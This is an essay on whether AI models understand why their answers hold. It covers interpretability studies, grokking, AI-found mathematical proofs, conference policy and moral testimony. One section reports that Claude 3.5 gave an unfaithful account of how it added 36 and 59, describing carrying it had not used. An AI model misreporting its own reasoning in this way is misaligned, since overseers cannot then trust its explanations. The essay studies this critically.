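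Familiarity also still makes some questions easier. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models and people on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit several clues, and both did better when the answer was a familiar word. The puzzles depend on thinking of the right word, so this is less surprising than GPT-4's trouble with ciphers, where the word is already given in code. When people do better with familiar words, nobody concludes that they don't understand the clues.

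A model could apply a changed rule correctly without knowing the reason for it. For example, it could get every base-9 sum right by following the instruction "carry when you reach the base". Testing whether it knows the reason requires questions that the instruction doesn't answer, such as how to carry when adding times in days, hours, minutes and seconds. Seconds and minutes carry at 60 and hours carry at 24, so there is no single base. A model that understands carrying could work out what to do from the fact that each column counts groups of the next smaller unit.

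Even that question is a useful test only while it is unfamiliar. Kelly and colleagues have released only 112 of the 544 questions in their own test, counting each version separately, and are keeping the rest private so that they don't end up in training data.

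## What do a model's internal workings show?

It is hard to be sure that a test question is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers can also examine the calculation itself to find out how a model reached an answer. They can record every number inside the model as it answers, change some of them, and run the model again. They call this work *mechanistic interpretability*.

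### Finding a feature and testing it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. We can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in that space that stands for a thing or a property. If one direction stands for "furry", a text about kittens will put the point further along it than a text about tax.

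Features are hard to spot because a layer seems to store more of them than it has neurons, the units that each produce one of its activations. The features' directions overlap a little, and a single neuron contributes to many of them. Researchers separate the features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second neural network that learns to rebuild the activations from a much larger set of directions, using only a few at a time. They then check which texts activate each direction most strongly.

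*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature that researchers found this way in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was the bridge's name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", a text in another language or a photograph. Other bridges activated it only weakly, so it was not a general feature for bridges or landmarks.

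This shows only that the feature and the bridge occur together. To find out whether the feature affected the model's answers, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. The model normally says it has no physical form when asked, but with this change it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This is the kind of experiment that causal theories of basing suggest.

Such interventions matter because sparse autoencoders are not fully reliable. Beckmann and Queloz note that the directions these autoencoders find may differ from those the model uses, and that some are statistical artifacts.

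A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carry out a computation. One of the simplest completes repeated phrases. Suppose a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and the word "Michael" comes up again. One part of the model has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael", and a later part uses that mark to make "Jordan" the likely next word. The circuit works just as well on random strings of tokens, so it can't depend on having memorized the name.

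### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure.

*Conceptual understanding* requires a feature that brings together many descriptions of one thing, as the bridge feature does.

*State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between features that match the facts. When the bridge feature is active, for example, learned connections can activate features for San Francisco and for the year the bridge opened. Some models also update such facts as they process their input. Othello-GPT, the small network that learned Othello from written moves, keeps a record of the board. Researchers discovered this with *linear probes*, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's activations to test whether a particular quantity can be read from them. The probes identified almost perfectly whether each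 square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. When the researchers altered the record of a disc, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

*Principled understanding* requires a compact circuit that replaces a list of memorized facts. This level bears most directly on understanding why, because a principle can supply answers for cases that nobody has listed, as Hills's third and fourth abilities require. The boy in the house-fire case has some concept of a fire and a stored connection between this fire and faulty wiring, but that connection doesn't help him with the neighbours' house. A model that has only connected its features for the fire and the faulty wiring has the same limitation.

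The middle level is also somewhat relevant. Othello-GPT's record of the board works a little like the map in Grimm's later account of understanding, since changing one part has the right effects elsewhere.

### A network that stopped memorizing

The clearest case of a principle replacing memorized facts comes from addition modulo 113, in which counting goes from 0 to 112 and then starts again at 0. For example, 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

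In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received the numbers as bare labels, so nothing indicated that 56 comes after 55. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

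Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing. It had placed the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. It used several such circles, on each of which one step along the loop is a turn of

w = 2πk/113,

where k is a whole number. After 113 steps the angle has made exactly k full turns and is back where it started. So 126 steps end in the same place as 13 steps, and the network never needs a separate operation for subtracting 113.

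A point on a circle has a cosine and a sine as its coordinates. The network starts with the coordinates for a and for b, and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

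A cosine is highest, at exactly 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when c is the right answer. But on any one circle some wrong answers come very close, so the network adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 55 + 71, the scores for the right answer and two wrong ones are as follows. (The network weights the circles somewhat unequally, which the table ignores.)

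| k | c = 13 | c = 14 | c = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The circle with k = 14 can hardly tell 21 from 13, but the one with k = 35 rules it out.

This explains how the network can answer sums it wasn't trained on. To add 55 and 71, it only needs the right place for each number on each circle, and each of the 113 numbers appears in dozens of the training sums. The identities then give the answer for any pair.

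Nanda and colleagues could read the identities off the network. For k = 14, one combination of neurons came to about

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

and the identity requires the two coefficients to be equal. They also intervened. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's errors much worse. Removing everything except those five made its predictions better, and its penalty fell by 70%.

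The network also shifted from memorizing to using a general method more gradually than the sudden jump in accuracy suggests. It memorized its training sums during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it built the circuit, but its results on unseen sums barely changed. Then *weight decay*, a part of training that shrinks parameters, removed most of what the network had memorized, and its scores on unseen sums jumped. Testing only its answers would therefore have missed the general method for thousands of passes while it was developing. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks' scores on unseen sums never jumped.

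Small networks have since turned up with related methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that produces its answers as images. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) looked at multiplication on a loop, which earlier researchers had found much harder to interpret, and found that the network turns it into addition. The trick is easiest to see modulo 7, where the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 6:

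3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5, 3⁶ = 1.

In arithmetic modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents. This gives 3⁵, which equals 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5.

However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings in earlier studies led to different circuits, even for plain modular addition.

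### From Dallas to Austin

A language model is far larger than these networks and learns many tasks at once, so researchers usually trace one answer at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released publicly. Its graphs show which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

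One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could complete this correctly if it had memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an account of the study, describes a graph in which the model first got from Dallas to Texas, then combined Texas with the idea of naming a capital to get Austin, without writing anything down.

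The researchers tested that step by replacing the features for Texas with features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", according to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the study. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced that answer.

Here the basis of the model's answer seems to match the explanatory reason. Austin is the right answer partly because Dallas is in Texas, and the model answered "Austin" partly because it had identified the state as Texas. The waiter's announcement, by contrast, had nothing to do with the hives. But the model had only put two facts together. Austin is the capital of Texas because of nineteenth-century politics, and the graph doesn't show whether the model understands that history.

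In another intervention, the researchers changed the relation the model applied to a word without changing the word itself. The model normally completes "the opposite of small is" with "large". When the researchers replaced the activity for "antonym" with activity for "synonym", it answered "little".

These examples are clearer than most. Seven Mental's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of notes on the study, reports that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. The answers to the other prompts might come from messier processes, or the method might be bad at tracing them.

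### How Claude added 36 and 59

In a less flattering example from the same line of research, Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 through several parallel calculations, according to Beckmann and Queloz. A rough calculation gave a total of about 92. A more exact one gave the last digit, 5, and another gave the last two digits, 95. Together they produced the right answer.

When someone asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic found no sign that it had used this method. The explanation was therefore unfaithful, but it correctly explained why the answer is 95. The model had probably learned to add from sums in its training text and to explain addition from explanations there, and nothing in pretraining forces those two abilities to connect. Broersen's argument about stated rules and actual play in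 chess fits this case well.

The parallel calculations are more than a trick, though, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, and a calculation that uses this fact works whatever the other digits are. Beckmann and Queloz compare this calculation to the way people carry. Many people also estimate a total before working it out, and might describe carrying if asked how they did it.

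Such calculations lack flexibility. A model that has learned that 6 and 5 make a number ending in 1 will get the last digit wrong in base 9, where it should be 2. This may be part of why models did so much worse in base 9, and why written reasoning helps.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. His laws predicted where a planet would be, but not why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which pulls two bodies together with a force

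F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits would make the same advance. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems whose planets followed Newton's laws. The network predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

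They then trained it a little further on a new task, which was to predict the force on each planet. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces and let the network fill in the rest. Its predictions were poor. They also trained it to predict the size of the force across thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

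F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't even mention distance.

These odd results mainly show that no simple law fitted the network's predictions, not that the network had stored five different laws. A program that searches for formulas will return one whatever data it gets. But the same search did find Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple program that had the true masses and distances.

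Vafa and colleagues' *inductive bias probe* measures how a network generalizes from a few new examples, rather than what can be read from its activations. In the general form of the method, they trained the network on 100 small, made-up datasets. The right answers in each dataset depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relied on those quantities should make similar predictions for two orbits when the quantities are similar. This network often made different predictions for similar orbits and similar predictions for very different ones.

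The method is a good test of whether a network can use what it has learned for a new purpose, which is close to Hills's fourth ability. But researchers must decide in advance which theory to test for, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, and a network that fails to adapt after brief training may still use something like the theory in its original task.

The orbit alone also doesn't determine the size of the force, because a light planet and a heavier one can follow practically the same orbit around a star. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two true force values from each test system, which left distance as the only variable. The simple program still had an advantage, because it received the masses directly.

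They also gave a version of the task to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most results were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems. The prompt also called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models had to recognize what they were looking at before they could apply Newton's law. The result fits Jullien and colleagues' finding that models could recognize medical rules more reliably than they could tell when to use them.

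In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the network had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring values. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out accurate distances.

Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999), but the size and shape of the ellipse less well.

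A rough version of the calculation shows why two positions lead to Newton. If **r**ₜ is the planet's position now and M is the Sun's mass, then after a short time Δt its next position is approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM **r**ₜ / |**r**ₜ|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the Sun's pull. Two positions give a network too little information to fit an ellipse in the usual way, but enough to calculate the pull.

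The networks given more of the orbit predicted it more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training that rewards only good predictions may favor Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues had to limit the network's input to get the deeper explanation. Even then, their probes showed only that the force was present in the activations. The researchers did not test whether changing it would change the predictions.

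Vafa and colleagues' results also complicate the findings on Othello-GPT. They trained networks on Othello games and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong in ways that left the legal moves the same, as if the networks had tracked only as much of the board as they needed to determine those moves. That need not contradict the earlier studies, since a network could contain a record of the board and not use all of it when learning something new. Training on games also helped their transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learn a new task. It identified which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network without that training.

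### Is a circuit for a rule a grasp of why it holds?

A child can learn a short rule for dividing fractions, invert and multiply, and use it on fractions she has never seen without knowing why it works. One could object that the modular addition network has likewise replaced a table of answers with a rule, but that nothing in it represents why the rule works.

Beckmann and Queloz think the circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers have set for understanding why, because it relies on facts about geometry, brings thousands of sums under one principle, and gives correct answers beyond its training data. Some critics say that models only have procedures, but Beckmann and Queloz reply that a procedure can embody a grasp of structure. They call the circuit's understanding *crystallized* because it is fixed when training ends.

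They have a point about the sums. The answer to 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 steps round a loop of 113 end at 13, and the circuit calculates roughly that. The classroom rhyme contains nothing comparable about jugs and glasses. But the network has few of the abilities Hills describes. It cannot follow or give an explanation, and it could not add on a loop of 60, because it has learned places only for the numbers on a loop of 113. It could not multiply either, although *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that much the same method would work. A pupil who understood why the method worked could at least handle the loop of 60. So the circuit shows that a network can get from the facts to a principle behind them, but understanding that principle would take more.

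We shouldn't demand too much here. Few people who use the angle identities could prove them, and every explanation stops somewhere.

Beckmann and Queloz contrast crystallized understanding with fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle on the spot. They wrote that language models usually struggled with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Reasoning models have since scored much higher, which is good evidence that models can find new rules. The scores don't show what kind of circuit the models use to find them.

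Their main reservation is that a model rarely has just one way of doing a task. It has what they call a "motley mix" of memorized answers, shortcuts and principled circuits, which run at the same time and can reinforce or override one another. For example, the premises "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" imply that some apples are institutions, but models are less likely to accept this than an equally valid argument about fruit. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logic correctly, and other circuits that respond to how plausible the statements are and can override the first.

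In one experiment, researchers removed the parameters that matter only for particular inputs and kept those that matter for many. The model lost much of its ability to recite training text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. So whether a model recites or reasons depends on which part of it is examined.

People also use shortcuts, and they also find a valid argument harder to accept when its conclusion is absurd. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and override a shortcut, and that people look for a few principles that explain a lot. Models may gain some of this ability when they write out their reasoning, but in the Dallas and addition examples the model answered without doing so. Because the mechanisms run side by side, finding a principled circuit in a model does not show that the circuit produced a particular answer.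 Researchers have to trace that answer, as they did with Austin.

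## Do new proofs found by AI show that it knows why?

Open problems in mathematics are an even better test than rare ciphers or base-9 sums, because nobody can memorize an answer that doesn't exist yet. In 2026 AI systems, and people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of these problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) looked at the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Thirty-two of them were solved in about six months, which is more than between 1992 and 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

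A model that only repeated familiar statements could not have found new proofs. It is harder to say whether the models know why their theorems are true, because a proof can show that a theorem is true without showing why.

### Two problems that AI settled

The invariant subspace problem is about *operators*, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. Turning a globe is an example. The rotation moves nearly every line through the centre, but it leaves the axis where it is, so the axis is an *invariant subspace*. The problem asks whether every operator has one in a *Hilbert space* with infinitely many dimensions, which still has lengths and angles like ordinary space. The zero point and the whole space don't count. (The exact question is about bounded operators on separable complex Hilbert spaces, and about closed subspaces, which contain all their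 own limit points.)

In one such space, each point is an endless list of numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. One operator on this space moves every number one place to the right and puts a 0 in front. If a list starts with 0, the shifted list does too, so the lists that start with 0 form an invariant subspace. Most operators that people can easily write down have one.

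In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof, found by an internal Claude model, that some operators do not. The proof describes one such operator, built from many small shifting blocks. The proof is only five pages long, according to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. The model also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

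Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check of the Lean proof. The auditors rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. These programs can't check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, so the auditors also unpacked the definitions. They confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces, not the wider class of Banach spaces, for which Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the 1980s.

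Then they removed the word "closed". That makes the claim false, because applying the operator to one point repeatedly and combining the results gives an invariant subspace. The proof should then fail, and it did. The audit also lists two preprints from 2023 that claimed the opposite answer, so earlier work on the problem would, if anything, have misled the model.

The other problem is how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers. If each matrix has n rows and n columns, the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If a program splits each large matrix into four blocks and uses Strassen's method to multiply the blocks, splitting them again in the same way, doubling n multiplies the number of multiplications by 7. Since 2^2.81 is about 7, the total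 is about n^2.81.

The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) recounts that researchers had lowered the upper limit to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

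OpenAI had already released a method in October that reaches 9/4. The new part is the proof that no method can do better. If a better method existed, one could use it to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would eventually make the network smaller than another theorem allows.

Several mathematicians have re-proved the October result in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) wrote it up for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI formalized the exponent of 9/4 in Lean for programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the written proof also covers division. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two checking programs accepted an independent rebuild of the Lean proof of the theorem about networks.

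### Proofs that show why

A proof is the best possible evidence that a theorem is true, but it may not explain why, just as the hives were good evidence of the boy's allergic reaction but didn't explain it. Aristotle distinguished demonstrating *that* something is so from demonstrating *why*. In the early nineteenth century, the Bohemian mathematician and philosopher Bernard Bolzano complained that many accepted proofs made a theorem certain without showing what it rested on.

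Take the formula for adding up the first n whole numbers:

1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2.

One proof uses *induction*. The formula works for n = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. Now suppose it works for some number k. Adding the next number, k + 1, gives

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

which is what the formula gives for k + 1. So it works for 1, therefore for 2, therefore for 3, and so on forever.

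The other proof writes the sum twice, once in each direction:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ... | n − 1 | n |
| n | n − 1 | ... | 2 | 1 |

Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row adds up to half of that.

Both proofs are sound. Most people feel that pairing the numbers shows why the formula is true, while induction only convinces them that it is. Induction also requires having the formula at the start, whereas pairing produces it.

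In 1978, the philosopher of mathematics Mark Steiner tried to say what the difference is. On his account, an explanatory proof depends on a property that distinguishes the objects in the theorem from similar ones. If we put a different object into the proof, we can see how the result changes, or why the proof stops working. The pairing proof depends on the numbers going up by equal steps. For 3 + 7 + 11 + ... + (4n − 1), every column adds up to 4n + 2, so the sum is n(4n + 2)/2. Pairing fails for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 because the steps are unequal, so the outer pair adds up to 9 and the inner pair to 6.

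Marc Lange's account starts from what is striking about a theorem. One of Lange's examples uses the number pad of a calculator. Pick any row, column or diagonal and read its three digits forwards and then backwards, so that the bottom row gives 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them can be divided by 37. Doing the sixteen divisions proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. A better proof notices that the digits are always evenly spaced. If they are a, a + d and a + 2d, the six-digit number is

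1221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1221 is 33 × 37. What is striking is that all sixteen numbers have a divisor in common, and the proof gets this from something else that they all have in common. For Lange, that is why it explains the result.

Lange has also argued that proofs by induction generally don't explain what they prove. If the usual proof, which starts from 1, did explain the formula, then the formula's working for 1 would help to explain why it works for 5. But we could also start at 5 and work both up and down, and then its working for 5 would help to explain why it works for 1. Explanations shouldn't be circular. One could reply that starting from 1 is special because we build up the whole numbers from 1.

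A more general objection is that whether a proof explains depends on who reads it. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that a proof explains only as an answer to a particular question that someone has asked. The objection is a particular difficulty for Lange, because what strikes one reader may bore another. It is partly right, since a child who can't follow algebra gets no explanation from 1221 × (91a + 10d). But the pairing proof carries over to 3 + 7 + 11 whether or not a reader notices.

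The audience matters more as proofs get longer. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge had released millions of lines of Lean but no written paper. No person could keep all of that in mind, so if a proof can only explain something *to* someone, the first to get an explanation from this one could be a machine.

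The proof about matrix multiplication seems to contain an explanation. According to Maier, it assigns each calculation a value that behaves like a distance, and the number 9/4 comes from a figure with three arms of equal length. Steiner would probably accept this as an explanation, because the figure shows why the number is 9/4 rather than another. The Lean version also covers rectangular matrices, so the argument carries over to related cases.

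The invariant subspace proof is harder to classify because it gives a counterexample. A counterexample can show that a general claim is false without explaining why, as a black swan disproves "all swans are white" without explaining why some swans are black. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a walkthrough of how the blocks fit together, which is closer to what someone asking why would want.

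### Could a search find a proof without understanding it?

In principle, a computer could find a proof of any provable theorem without any understanding. It would generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, until a checking program accepted one as a proof of the theorem.

Like Block's machine with its stored conversations, this is possible only in principle. The Lean files for the invariant subspace result have 3,753 lines. If there were only ten options for each line, there would be 10^3753 versions to check. Checking each line as soon as it is written would rule out invalid steps, but most valid steps don't help prove the result, and a checker can't identify the ones that do.

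Current systems search far less than that. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per problem, which is a lot of writing by human standards but far too little to succeed by trying every possibility. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on most of them, and about a tenth of the 372 results were neither full solutions nor solutions of special cases. These failures don't suggest that the successes were luck, though, because a long proof is very unlikely to be found by chance.

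Finding a counterexample, a single case that breaks a rule, might need less insight than other kinds of proof. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%. djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most-mentioned problems, slightly lower than the share among human solutions over the past decade.

So the system must have some way of choosing promising steps. That could be a grasp of why things are true, or a huge collection of habits of the form "with a problem like this, try that". Wings evolved through variation and selection, without any understanding of lift. A model that proposes steps and a checker that rejects the bad ones could, to some extent, find proofs in a similar way.

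Mathematicians who have read the proofs describe more than a collection of habits. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", use a favorite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. To use someone else's trick on such different problems, a person would have to see what makes it work, which is close to the abilities on Hills's list that are hardest to fake. But a model could also find such uses by trying every published trick on every problem, which no person has time to do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers and expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with these ideas once they understand them.

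That may take a while. Henry Wilton, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality and expected checking and understanding them to take months. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI-generated proof for one of their own open problems. Repeated AI checks found no faults, but the researcher struggled to see the intuition behind the proof, even though it was in their own field, and eventually decided it would be easiest to prove the result themselves.

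These comments are about the ideas in the proofs. A proof may contain an idea that its finder did not grasp, just as a chess commentator can sometimes explain a move better than the player who made it. A badly written proof also doesn't show that its finder lacked the idea.

The new proofs are evidence about what a model bases its claims on. GPT-3.5 could say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true because people had written that it is. Nobody had written a correct solution to the invariant subspace problem, so the model working on it needed an argument. METR found that models' written reasoning is most informative when they can't reach the answer without it, and a new proof is an extreme case of this.

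Learning from other people's writing can even hinder a model. In August 2026, Anthropic published a result by Claude about the Riemann zeta function and reported that Claude had been skeptical of it at first and needed some encouraging prompts. Anthropic guessed that Claude had learned from its training text that open problems are hard and that AI is limited.

Anthropic also released Claude's explanation of how it reached the result, and detailed transcripts. Readers can compare the explanation with the transcripts, which is useful because the explanation could be as unfaithful as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results.

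These proofs are strong evidence that models can draw new conclusions from mathematical reasons, but weaker evidence that a model knows why a given theorem is true. To find that out, someone would have to ask the model which assumptions the proof could do without and what would happen if an assumption changed.

### Authors who can't explain their own papers

People can prove something without seeing why it is true. Students who have learned the pattern of an induction can prove formulas they have never seen just by doing the algebra, with no idea why the formulas hold. Yet when a person proves a famous conjecture, we assume that they understand the proof. One mathematician said that a human who had achieved OpenAI's October results would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

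STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has new rules for 2027 because AI has made it possible to produce research papers without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes authors who use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee expects that such authors could not explain their result well or say what to work on next.

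Each author may now submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the submissions are public. For every paper, one author must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say the talk should explain the key ideas and the intuition behind the proofs, and reflect the authors' own understanding. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

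A talk is a fairly weak test, since an author could memorize a script written by a model. Questions would be harder for the author to prepare for, and asking them would also be a good way to test the model.

The committee acted on an expectation and gives no count of such authors. Its rules also concern people who submit a proof that a machine found, so these authors are much like the boy repeating what the fire chief said. They show that someone can have a correct proof, and even get credit for it, without understanding it. The student doing inductions is a better example of *finding* a proof without understanding it, although induction follows a very simple recipe and a proof like the one about matrix multiplication does not.

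### What happens without a checker

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, because software such as Lean can check mathematical proofs. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive it sounds, so developers can catch a model's mistakes during and after training.

Even in mathematics, work is less reliable without this step. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the results without one, all in algebraic geometry, after a sign error was found.

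No program can check each step of a model's explanation of why a war broke out. Historians can look for documents that contradict the explanation, but they can't rerun events with one cause removed. Training mostly rewards such explanations for looking right. Doctors can at least wait to see whether a patient recovers, but people don't even agree on what would count as checking a moral verdict.

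## Why does ethics ask for reasons and not only right answers?

Many philosophers think that someone who holds a correct moral view only because another person said so is missing something. We don't usually think this about someone who takes a guard's word for a train time.

### The puzzle of moral testimony

Suppose you are wondering whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, observes that you can ask a friend whether animals suffer and simply believe her. You can also discuss the moral question with her and weigh what she says. But many people find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because she says so. Hills calls a moral verdict given without reasons *pure moral testimony*.

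If your friend tells you that eating meat is wrong, and she is right and you have good reason to trust her, you have apparently learned something by taking her word for it. Knowledge is normally worth having, so it is puzzling that taking her word should seem odd.

Perhaps people are uneasy about moral testimony because there is no moral knowledge to pass on. Hills replies that anyone who believed this should stop making moral judgments altogether, whereas people who are uneasy think they should make up their own minds. Or they may be uneasy because moral experts are hard to identify, since nobody accredits them and sensible people disagree. That is a good reason to be careful about whom you trust, but it is also a reason to doubt your own judgment.

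Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, avoids the problem of finding a moral expert by imagining a phone app that we know answers moral questions reliably. Howell thinks there would still be something wrong with simply believing its answers. Howell also imagines a man with amnesia. If the man discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. But it seems a mistake for him to readopt the belief that abortion is wrong just because he used to hold it, even though he would be trusting only himself.

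### Hills's argument

Hills thinks that pure moral testimony can give us knowledge but that in ethics we need something more. The argument, which dates from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), goes roughly like this:

1. In moral matters, we should try to understand why acts are right or wrong, and not only know that they are.
2. We need this understanding to justify ourselves to others, to have a good character, and to act in ways that have moral worth.
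3. Believing a moral claim on someone's word does not usually give us this understanding.
4. So we have strong reasons not to rely on moral testimony.

We need reasons to justify ourselves to others. If you refuse to serve meat at your wedding and a guest asks why, "my friend says it's wrong" doesn't explain what is wrong with serving it. Howell similarly argues that someone who has only used the app to look up whether it is wrong to hurt animals that cannot reason could not defend the answer. They might also fail to see how it bears on animals that have no conception of themselves. Howell adds that this affects whether a person can legitimately judge others, or take part as a citizen in governing them.

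Hills describes a virtuous person as a moral compass, someone who responds to moral reasons directly rather than through other people's judgments. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* connects this with Aristotle, who compared a virtuous person to a carpenter's rule. Someone who depends on other people's judgments won't know what to do without them.

An act can be right but lack moral worth, meaning that the person who does it deserves no credit for it. This part of the argument needs more explanation.

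### The honest shopkeepers

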